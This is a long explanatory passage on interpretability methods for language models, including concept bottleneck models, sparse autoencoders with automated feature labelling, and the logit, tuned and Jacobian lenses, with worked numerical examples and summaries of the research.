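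A loan officer can also correct a concept by hand. If the applicant's pay only looked irregular because her employer had changed its payday, the officer can set "irregular income" to 0. Her score then rises to 0.56 and the lender approves the loan. The eye doctor could use such a model to give less weight to one kind of damage. Checking every concept would take too long, and Dalal and colleagues mention a rule that Chauhan and colleagues (2023) developed for choosing which concepts a person should label.

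The drawback is that the list has to contain every concept the model needs. If repayment also depends on the applicant's savings and the list has no concept for savings, the model will make worse predictions or pass the information along in another way.

### When a concept carries something else

Suppose a second applicant differs from the first only in her postcode. Her debts and pay record are the same, but the model gives her 0.2 instead of 0.5 for "irregular income". Her loan score is 0.80 − 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.50, so she gets the loan. If people in some postcodes repay more often and the list has no concept for postcode, training can improve the predictions by letting postcode shift the score for irregular income.

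This is concept leakage, which is hard to notice because the arithmetic is still right. Irregular income did lower one score by 0.15 and the other by 0.06, and changing the concept will have exactly the effect the formula predicts. Madsen and colleagues distinguish between causal faithfulness, where the explanation correctly describes a variable's effect, and semantic faithfulness, where the words correctly describe the variable. The lender's explanation is causally faithful but not semantically faithful, because the applicant would hear that her income was too irregular when the real reason was partly where she lives.

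The lender can test for leakage by checking whether concept scores still depend on postcode among applicants with identical pay records. It can only do this for information it thinks to check. It could also round each concept score to 0 or 1, which leaves less room for hidden information but removes real differences of degree.

Some text embeddings are built entirely from answers to yes-or-no questions. A developer writes a list of questions, such as "Does the text mention a salary?", "Is the writer complaining?" and "Does it give a date?", and a language model answers them for every text. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a text that mentions a salary and a date but contains no complaint becomes (1, 0, 1). Every dimension has a meaning that anyone can read, and its value records only the answer to that question. The answers can still be wrong, for instance if the language model mistakes blunt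 writing for a complaint. Such an embedding also replaces a model's own vectors instead of translating them. To translate an existing model's activations, a researcher would have to train probes to predict the answers from them.

Another remedy is to add unnamed concepts alongside the named ones to hold the extra information. Madsen and colleagues describe a design by Ismail and colleagues (2024) that does this, using a training penalty to keep the two sets at right angles so that they carry different information. In the lender's model, postcode could then affect the score through an unnamed concept without distorting "irregular income". The explanation becomes more accurate but less complete, because part of the decision now has no description.

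### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

Early bottleneck models for text had short word lists. Madsen and colleagues mention one from 2025 that sorted news using categories such as world, sport, business and technology. Their own model, Steerling-8B, is a general language model with 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. The company Guide Labs presented it in August 2026.

The list was too long for any team to write and apply by hand, so the researchers had a language model attach short tags to 44 million passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. A program grouped similar tags, and a language model named each group and merged near-duplicates. Another program then labelled all 1.5 trillion tokens of the training text with the resulting concepts. People checked a sample. They read lists of the words most typical of each concept and judged that 55% of the lists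 formed a recognizable concept, 17% did not, and the rest were borderline. For 34 of the concepts, they also rated possible names without knowing who had written them. They gave the language model's names an average of 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for names written by other people. So the vocabulary is mostly readable, but people had less of a part in choosing it than in choosing the students' words for Sokoban.

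Each label records only whether a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but the model has to score each token. During training, the program therefore combines the token scores into the probability that the concept occurs at least once, and compares this with the label. If three tokens have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for "taxation", that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

The concepts come between the last transformer layer and the unembedding. At this point the model splits its vector h into three parts:

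h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has its own direction, which the model multiplies by the concept's score. Because the unembedding only takes weighted sums, the score of every possible next word splits into the same three parts, which come from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder. If the named concepts contribute 2.1 to the score of "tax", the unnamed ones 0.9 and the remainder 0.4, the total is 3.4. A user can raise or lower a concept's score and calculate in advance how the word scores will change at that step.

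This design keeps all the information, unlike a strict bottleneck, because the remainder is defined as whatever the named concepts leave out. The split is therefore exact even if the concepts contribute almost nothing. To keep the model from depending on the remainder, the researchers randomly drop parts of it during training. They report that larger models rely more on the concepts and less on the remainder to make predictions.

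They also report that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of open models of similar size on standard benchmarks. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the gap doesn't show how much the concepts reduce performance. A better test is to train models with and without the concept module using equal computation. Madsen and colleagues did this over a thousandfold range of computation and found a small loss in performance that did not grow with scale. If this also holds for much larger models, named concepts would require far less extra computation than OpenAI's weight-sparse models, which need at least 100 times as much computation as ordinary ones.

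They also explain less of the model. The layers before the concept module are as hard to interpret as those in any other transformer, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim otherwise. If Steerling-8B answered "Austin" to the question about Dallas, the split might show that a concept for Texas contributed to the answer, but not how the model got from Dallas to Texas. There are also many more unnamed concepts than named ones, and understanding what the unnamed ones contribute still requires finding out what they mean.

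## Concepts found in the vectors and named afterwards

A researcher who starts from a word list can find only the concepts on it. The lender's language model might lower the scores of people who always transfer round sums, but probably nobody has collected examples of that habit. The alternative is to look for units in the activations first, then work out what each one responds to and name it. Independent component analysis finds such units in word embeddings, but it can't find more of them than the vectors have dimensions. Sparse autoencoders don't have this limit, and they became the standard tool for language models.

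### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a target model. Its encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers, the code, which has one entry per feature. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its entry and adds the results, which should come close to x again:

entry i of the code: fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

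rebuilt activation: x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The encoder measures x along eᵢ, the decoder adds dᵢ, and bᵢ and c are constants. Training adjusts all of these. The full set of directions dᵢ is called the dictionary.

In the example with three colours in two dimensions, green light of strength 2 gave the activation (−1, 1.73). If the encoder and decoder both use the three colour directions and the constants are zero, the code is (0, 2, 0), with one entry per colour. The decoder then multiplies the green direction by 2, which gives the original activation, (−1, 1.73).

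We knew the colour directions in advance. An autoencoder has to find its directions from activations alone, by making this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = (distance between x and x̂)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

This form assumes that every direction dᵢ has length 1. The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activation, and the second penalizes large codes, with λ setting the weight of the second term. The code (1, 3, 1) also rebuilds (−1, 1.73) exactly, but its entries add up to 5 instead of 2. With λ = 0.1, its loss is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for (0, 2, 0). The penalty therefore favors codes with few active entries. It also makes those entries slightly too small, because (0, 1.95, 0) has an even lower loss of 0.1975. TopK autoencoders avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries.

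Neither term in the autoencoder's loss measures whether people can understand the directions it finds. Researchers hope that if a few directions are enough to rebuild each activation, people will be able to name them, but a low loss doesn't guarantee this. Suppose red and green light nearly always occur together at equal strength. At strength 1, their vectors add up to (0.5, 0.87), which has length 1. An autoencoder with a direction for yellow can rebuild that sum with a single entry of 1, whereas one with separate directions for red and green needs an entry of 1 for each. The loss is lower with yellow, even if every lamp in the data is red, green or blue.

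### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

The first tests used very small language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (May 2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. An average of fewer than 300 features were active per token.

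One feature had its highest values almost only for references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also active for the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Japanese, Russian and Greek, and for photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned from text alone. It had lower values for a wider range of subjects, including other bridges and monuments.

Another feature was active when a Python program contained "rihgt", a misspelling of "right". It stayed inactive for the same mistake in an English sentence, which ruled out a feature for typing mistakes in general. It was also active for similar mistakes in two other programming languages, and for dividing by zero, where nothing is misspelled. The researchers labelled it as a feature for errors in code. These checks are more informative than a longer list of top examples because each could rule out a plausible label.

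The researchers also steered the model by fixing features at chosen values. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised the code-error feature, Claude reported an error in a correct program. When they pushed that feature far below zero and gave Claude a faulty program, it gave the output the program would have produced without the fault. These effects match the features' labels, but the values lie far outside the normal range. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses a case in which changing an activation altered the answer through a route the model had not been using. A feature's effect under steering may therefore differ from what it normally does.

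The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the originals, so up to 35% was missing. If a researcher replaces an activation with its rebuilt version, this loss alone may change the model's answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change to the original activation. To lower a feature from 5 to 0, for example, the researcher subtracts five times the feature's direction and leaves the rest unchanged.

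Claude could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The researchers estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would get its own feature only in a dictionary with about a billion active features. About 65% of the features in their largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million active features. They expected finding all the features with existing methods to take much more computation than training Claude.

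A concept that lacks its own feature may still be represented by several other features together. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

### Labels written by a language model

Nobody can read examples for 12 million features, so researchers have language models write the labels. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed the usual procedure for neurons, and others then used it for autoencoder features:

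1. Run a large collection of text through the target model and pick out the passages where the unit has its highest values.
2. Show these passages to a language model, with the unit's value next to each token, and ask for a short description of what the unit responds to. This is the label.
3. Give a second model only the label and some passages, and have it predict the unit's value at each token.
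4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and real values. This is the label's score. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label and score all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to OpenAI's summary, more than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. More capable models wrote higher-scoring labels, so current models would probably do better. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

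A better label writer doesn't fix the scoring. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that is active only for "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is scored on ten passages, the five where the neuron is most active and five chosen at random. If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random ones does. The label will therefore usually get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

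Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. They had a language model write sentences that fitted each label, and collected sentences that activated the neuron. The neurons were active for only 64% of the sentences that fitted their labels, and the labels fitted only 50% of the sentences that activated their neurons. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for instance, was inactive for a sentence about Thursday and active for one about Philadelphia. The researchers also swapped neurons' values between inputs and found no evidence that answers changed as the labels implied.

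A label can also name the wrong one of two things that usually occur together. Suppose a feature in the lender's model responds to irregular pay, and nearly all the people with irregular pay in the test passages are freelancers. The label "freelance work" will then predict the feature's values almost as well as "irregular pay" does. To tell which label is right, somebody has to test the feature on a passage about a freelancer with a fixed monthly fee or an employee whose wages vary. Ten passages from the same collection are unlikely to include either.

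In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) found this problem in models that describe images. One feature responded to tangled branches, but the pictures that activated it most also contained birds, so the usual procedure labelled it as a bird on a branch. They instead give the model a blank white image, add the feature's direction to the activations and ask the model to describe the image. For this feature, the model described thin branches with small berries.

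They then examined the 300 features where one of their scores differed most between the two methods. In one of the two models, the usual procedure with heat maps had labelled 125 background features as animals, while steering had labelled none that way. But steering alone produced worse labels overall. The researchers generated pictures from each label and checked how often those pictures activated the feature more than a random photograph did. For one model, they did so 68% of the time with labels from steering alone, 79% with labels from the top pictures and heat maps, and 84% when the labelling model had both kinds of input.

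Another improvement is to give a neuron with several meanings a separate label for each. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list everything that might activate a neuron and break the list into single conditions. A program groups similar conditions, and a language model writes a label for each group, then revises the label based on how well it predicts the neuron's values. The method found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and between two and three in two smaller models. Revising the labels raised their average scores by about 0.05 to 0.10. Separate labels are less likely to be vague because each covers only one meaning, but the scores still measure only correlation.

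### Whether the features belong to the model

Even a perfect label describes only a feature of the autoencoder. It does not show that the target model uses the same features as its own symbols.

One reason for doubt is that the features depend on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest, an effect called feature splitting. We therefore can't infer from any of these counts how many San Francisco concepts Claude has.

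Feature absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may be inactive for "lion" if "lion" has its own feature. The loss explains why. Suppose the direction for an initial L is (1, 0), and whatever else distinguishes "lion" is (0, 1). The activation for "lion" is then (1, 1). There are two ways to rebuild it:

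| Directions in the dictionary | Entries for "lion" | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both are exact, but the second has a smaller penalty. The feature for "lion" has absorbed the initial L, and the general feature has an exception that is missing from its label. In the lender's model, a feature for seasonal work might absorb irregular income in the same way. If the "irregular income" feature was then inactive for a ski instructor, a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had not used the instructor's irregular pay.

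Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that this follows from the loss. In an idealized autoencoder at its optimum, no feature is active only when another one is. Its dictionary therefore can't contain both a feature for "lion" and a feature for every word that starts with L, even if the target model arranges its concepts in that hierarchy. Splitting and absorption are thus poor evidence that the model lacks such a hierarchy, and if it has one, the dictionary can't be a faithful list of its concepts.

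A dictionary also depends on the random numbers from which training starts. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only these numbers. They matched features between the two runs and counted a match as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. When they trained nine autoencoders on a much smaller model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had good labels. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the feature matched to it in another run responded to single characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as "a pragmatically useful decomposition", not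 as a complete list of what the model uses.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual tests could detect a bad dictionary. They made three kinds of handicapped autoencoder by fixing the encoder directions at random values, fixing the decoder directions at random values, or keeping the decoder directions close to their random starting points. The handicapped versions did almost as well as normal ones:

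| Test | Normal | Handicapped |
|---|---|---|
| Labels predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Single features identify concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a feature changes the intended fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last kind of handicap is milder than it sounds. The researchers required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting point, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with some other direction that training finds. Two random directions in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions rarely have a similarity above 0.1, so these autoencoders could learn a good deal. Still, if a restricted dictionary scores almost as well as a normal one on such tests, a label score of 0.90 is weak evidence that the features are the model's own.

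Tests can be stricter on artificial data, where the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, some common and others very rare. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, found 43%. A dictionary can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well from features that don't match the true ones.

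### Comparisons with simple probes

If autoencoders find the model's concepts, their features should be good at detecting those concepts. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared these features with ordinary probes, which read the activations directly. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that some apparent advantages of autoencoders shrank when the probe could also use all the tokens of a text. On the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), probes detected the true features with an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that are found.

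Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2026 steering test in which autoencoders also did worse. Llama 3.1 8B had to answer in a chosen language. Adding the difference between the average activations for two languages scored 84.5, while making the same comparison with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap.

These comparisons favor probes because probes start with a named concept and labelled examples, which an autoencoder doesn't have. Once an autoencoder is trained, a researcher can often find a relevant feature with a few prompts. In several case studies, Templeton and colleagues used the same few prompts to make directions by subtracting activations. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the examples that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as intended.

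A lender with thousands of statements labelled "irregular" or "regular" should therefore train a probe. Someone who wants to know what else lowers an applicant's score could search the dictionary for candidates, such as a habit of transferring round sums, and then test them with new examples and interventions. The dictionary can be useful for this even if its entries don't match the concepts the model itself uses.

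### Which features come back

The differences between runs may also matter less than they seem to. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature of one run reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between.

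Removing the stable features made the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions much worse, while removing four times as many unstable ones made little difference. The unstable features were mostly about details of spelling and punctuation. Substrings came up in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% of the labels for stable features.

The unstable features also covered much the same part of the space in each run, though their individual directions differed, just as two people can describe positions on a field with different pairs of axes. A researcher can therefore trust such a region more than any single feature in it. But GPT-2 is small and old, and the dictionary had only 16,384 features. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, so the stable share is probably lower in the models people most want explained.

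In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) looked for conditions that would make training runs agree. They call an autoencoder identifiable if separate runs on unlimited data must give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from the order and sign of the features. They proved that two runs can learn the same dictionary and still produce different codes. For example, if both runs have directions for red, green, blue and yellow, one can encode (0.5, 0.87) as red plus green and the other as yellow. Each code is exact and has at most two active entries, but a reader would conclude from the first that two lamps were on.

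Nelson and colleagues address this by requiring features that occur together to have nearly perpendicular directions. The rebuilt vector should be about as long as the code, for every combination of features in the codes of any two inputs. Red and green at strength 1 fail this requirement, because the code (1, 1, 0, 0) has length 1.41 and the rebuilt vector has length 1. They prove that the codes are nearly identifiable if the requirement holds, the errors are small and the features occur in enough different combinations. They also changed the standard TopK design, for example by allowing negative entries so that opposites such as hot and cold can share a direction. The new versions rebuilt activations more accurately and were more consistent between runs.

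If the features are the model's own, different runs should agree on them, but agreement doesn't prove that they are, because every run could make the same mistake. For example, when red and green always occur together, every run might produce a feature for yellow instead of separate features for red and green.

### When a feature can match a human concept

Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of inputs, which lets them avoid the question of what a model's true concepts are. The concept "tiger" is the set of all tiger pictures, and a feature is the set of inputs for which it is active. Naming a feature then means finding a human concept whose set matches the feature's, and they show mathematically when a match is possible.

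A feature with a ReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose an activation has only one dimension, which holds a person's monthly income. One feature can match "above €3,000". No single feature can match "between €2,000 and €3,000", because there are other incomes on both sides, but two can if we require both to be active, one above €2,000 and one below €3,000. No number of features that must all be active can match "below €1,000 or above €8,000", because any such combination covers an unbroken range and would include the incomes in between.

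The same rule holds in more dimensions. When the data is a finite set of inputs, a finite group of features can match a concept only if no other input lies in the space between the concept's examples. If one does, a larger dictionary won't help. Even when a match is possible, the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

Searching for the features that match a concept can also give a different answer from naming each feature by its examples. A researcher who searches for "irregular income" may find three features that are active for every applicant with irregular pay. But the third feature's own examples may lead to the name "irregular income or Portuguese recipes". The three together might still pick out exactly the right applicants, although none does so alone.

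## Reading activations as words from the model's vocabulary

A language model's unembedding has a direction for every token in the vocabulary, so these directions already have names, unlike those a sparse autoencoder finds, which someone still has to name. The model uses the unembedding only after the last layer, but the residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer. A researcher can therefore apply the unembedding earlier and get a ranked list of words for any activation in the stream.

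### Stopping the model early

The simplest way to do this is the logit lens, which *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) credits to a 2020 post by the writer nostalgebraist. (A logit is a token's score before the model turns the scores into probabilities.) For an activation h, the formula is:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies to its last vector, W is the unembedding, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

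The tutorial *J-Space* (2026) tries this on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, with the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At the lower layers it examines, the lens gives words that could come next, such as "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

The logit lens is much less reliable in early layers, because only the last layers have to match the unembedding. Suppose the unembedding's directions are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "legs", but a middle layer stores the spider as (0, 1). A later layer adds (1, −1), so the final vector is (1, 0) and the model outputs "spider". Applying the unembedding at the middle layer would give "legs".

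*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) summarizes what Belrose and colleagues found when they examined the logit lens in 2023. The further apart two layers are, the more the statistics of their activations differ. The logit lens favors some tokens regardless of the input, and it fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

Belrose and colleagues addressed this problem with the tuned lens, which gives each layer its own matrix and constant vector. Training adjusts these to match the lens's prediction to the model's final output as closely as possible. This makes the tuned lens the best of these lenses at predicting the model's output, but a poor guide to the intermediate steps. In one comparison, the answer was "red" and the unstated intermediate step was "Mars". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onward.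 The logit lens did give "Mars", but before the 58% point it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues made this comparison in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. They also found that in roughly the first third of the model, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from the constant vector. Since this vector is the same for every input, it contains no information about any particular activation.

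### The average effect of a small change

Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures how a small change to an activation changes the final vectors, instead of relying on a trained prediction. In the two-dimensional example, adding (0, 0.01) at the middle layer adds (0.01, 0) to the final vector. The lens should therefore turn (0, 1) into (1, 0), which the unembedding correctly maps to "spider".

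For a real model, the effect of every such change fits into a table called a Jacobian matrix. The number in row i and column j states how fast the i-th number of the final vector changes when the j-th number of the activation changes. To build the lens for one layer, the researchers do the following:

1. Run a prompt through the model and pick a token position t.
2. Compute the Jacobian from the activation at t to the final vector at t, and to the final vector at every later position t′.
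3. Average over all these pairs of positions, then over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each.

In symbols:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J h))

The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which J leaves every vector unchanged. The J-lens takes more computation to set up, but only once per model. Reading an activation then takes one extra matrix multiplication.

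The average over prompts matters because a single prompt mixes what an activation stands for with how the model is using it. When the question is about legs, a small push towards "spider" also makes "eight" more likely. In most other texts about spiders, the same push would still make the word "spider" more likely at some point, but not "eight". Averaging over unrelated texts therefore keeps the effect on "spider" and weakens the effect on "eight".

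*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from the outside researcher Nanda, uses a similar argument to explain why the tuned lens skips steps. The tuned lens is trained to predict what the final layer will contain when the model processes a text about, say, basketball, so it learns everything that later layers tend to add. A tiny change does not set off most of that further processing.

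The J-lens also includes words that the model might say later. At the name "Michael Jordan", the model may already have retrieved "basketball", although that is unlikely to be the next word. Nanda points out that a version of the lens restricted to the current position does only slightly better than the logit lens on Gurnee and colleagues' tests. Most of the J-lens's improvement over the logit lens therefore comes from later positions.

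On Gemma, the J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21, several layers before the logit lens shows "spider". Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew the unspoken step. The J-lens found that step most reliably on all six sets, but its lead over the logit lens was modest on two.

### Twenty-five words at a time

The J-lens also gives each token a direction at each layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that a word's rank depends only on the dot product of the activation with that word's direction. The ranked list can be repetitive, because words like "spider" and "spiders" have similar directions and tend to score high together.

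To get a shorter inventory, Gurnee and colleagues rebuild the activation as a sum of a few word directions, each multiplied by a positive number. They limit the number of directions, usually to 25, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so many different sums could otherwise produce the same vector. In the middle layers, adding further word directions typically improved the match no more than adding random directions did.

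This resembles the code of a sparse autoencoder, except that nobody has to train a dictionary or label its entries, and it rebuilds much less of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues call the part that these few directions can rebuild the "J-space component"; a plainer name is the "word-like part".

### Soccer, rugby and an unspoken seven

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the J-lens gave the same word. But that word could be only what Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) calls a scoreboard, a record of a choice the model makes elsewhere.

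To rule this out, they measured the activations along the "Soccer" direction, subtracted that amount, and added the same amount along the "Rugby" direction, leaving everything else unchanged. The model then answered "Rugby". They repeated the experiment across 14 categories, such as countries and animals, always choosing a replacement that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers.

Next they tested whether the word-like part of an activation does more than the rest. They made a vector for each concept without using the lens, by asking the model "Tell me about" the concept, recording the activation before its reply and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a sum of 16 word directions and a remainder, scaled both to the same size and swapped each in turn:

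| What the researchers swapped | Replacement among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% of trials |
| The word-like part of the concept vector | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

Even the 5% depended on word directions. When the researchers held the relevant directions at their original values in all layers, swapping the remainder had no effect.

The lens consists of directions that make words more likely, so it is not very surprising that they change which word the model says. Detecting steps the model doesn't write out is a harder test. In one example, the model was told to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers the next piece of the copied word. None of the arithmetic appeared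 in the output. Without an instruction to do the calculation, the target numbers almost never appeared in the lens.

The lens also showed the steps of a longer calculation in the right order. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49 for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens's rankings for 21, 42 and 49 began to separate about 71% of the way through the model, and the values reached the top in that order. The researchers also moved activations between prompts and found that each value influenced the answer at about the depth where the lens had shown it.

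Changing a step the model doesn't write out can also change its answer. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Sonnet 4.5 outputs "8", but replacing "spider" with "ant" in its activations changes the output to "6". Across 50 questions of this type, the swap produced the intended answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The "spider" direction may contain a little of "8", in which case the swap could change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers themselves. Swapping the unspoken step took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses the step before it has computed the answer. In Nanda's tests on another model, however, the two swaps worked about equally well for some prompts, so the swap may change the answer directly in some cases.

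### Why the word-like part is so small

The word-like part held only 6% to 7% of the variance of a typical concept vector, which for a single vector means its share of the squared length. If the vector has length 1, a part with 6.25% of the variance has length 0.25, and the remainder has length 0.97. For complete activations, the word-like part never accounted for more than 10% beyond what the same number of random directions could.

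These shares are small partly because a few word directions can't cover much of a space with thousands of dimensions. An activation also carries information about grammar, position and the current token. When Gurnee and colleagues examined sparse autoencoder features, they found that most overlapped little with the word directions, and that those features were mainly about syntax and bookkeeping. Errors in the lens reduce the shares further, because any part of a concept's true direction that the lens misses is counted in the remainder.

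The word directions together usually span the whole space, so the figures don't mean that the word-like part occupies a tenth of the dimensions. The part is small only because the number of word directions that may be active at once is limited. The figures also don't measure how much the part matters. A short vector can have a large effect if later layers respond strongly to it, and later layers amplified word directions up to about ten times as much as random directions.

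The 59% and 5% figures compare changes of equal size, but in the original concept vector the remainder is nearly four times as long as the word-like part. The remainder might therefore have more effect in normal operation than 5% suggests. Another experiment partly addresses this concern. The researchers added concepts to the activations and asked the model which concept it noticed. The remainder produced few correct reports, even when they made it several times stronger.

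The remainder had more influence when a question had an unspoken step. Swapping the word-like part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when the researchers held the related word directions fixed. So the word-like part matters far more than its length suggests, at least in these tasks.

Word directions matter much less for ordinary text than for reasoning in several steps. The researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on questions with several steps fell to nearly zero, but the model could still judge whether a review was positive or pick a fact out of a passage. In another test, they gave the model Spanish passages and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for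 "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, although the lens had shown "Spanish" in both cases.

The lens can also miss a concept that affects the answer. Even if an investigator sees no word for nationality while the lender's model reads an application, nationality may have affected the score through the other 90% of the activation.

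### One token at a time

The lens can only show concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to combine them. For the lender, "irregular income" would at best appear as two words, possibly far apart in the list and mixed with words about something else. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* and an appendix by Gurnee and colleagues extend the method to phrases, but some concepts have no word or phrase that names them.

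The list also has no grammar to show how its words relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one idea about how many legs a spider has, or to three separate ideas. A description in full sentences could state the relation, but it might also state one that isn't in the activations.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain nothing word-like or whether the average effect is too crude to detect word-like content so far from the output. Even in the middle layers, they can't make sense of some lists, and they haven't measured how often this happens.

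The averaging also favors certain concepts. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that the lens favors what they call coherent features, directions along which a small change grows from layer to layer and has a similar effect in different contexts. If a direction means one thing in bank statements and another in recipes, its effects may partly cancel in the average, even if the model uses it in both.

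### Tests by other researchers

Nanda, Blank and Bhatia reproduced several of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens averaged over only 25 prompts. (Gurnee and colleagues had found that ten were enough to beat the older lenses.) Nanda and colleagues also found that on sentences whose genre or context was unclear, the lens gave Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean" or "this sentence". Subtracting the directions for these tokens made the model worse at working out the context, although Nanda calls this result preliminary. English vocabularies have few single tokens for such ideas, so the same lens on an English-language model might not have revealed them.

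*MicroLens* (2026) repeated the Dallas-Texas-Austin test with both lenses, swapping the state (for example, Texas for California) and checking whether the model gave the new state's capital. A second version used places around the world.

| Swap | US | World |
|---|---|---|
| State at the city's name, J-lens | 92% | 98% |
| State at the city's name, logit lens | 38% | 25% |
| State at the last word, J-lens | at most 8% | at most 22% |

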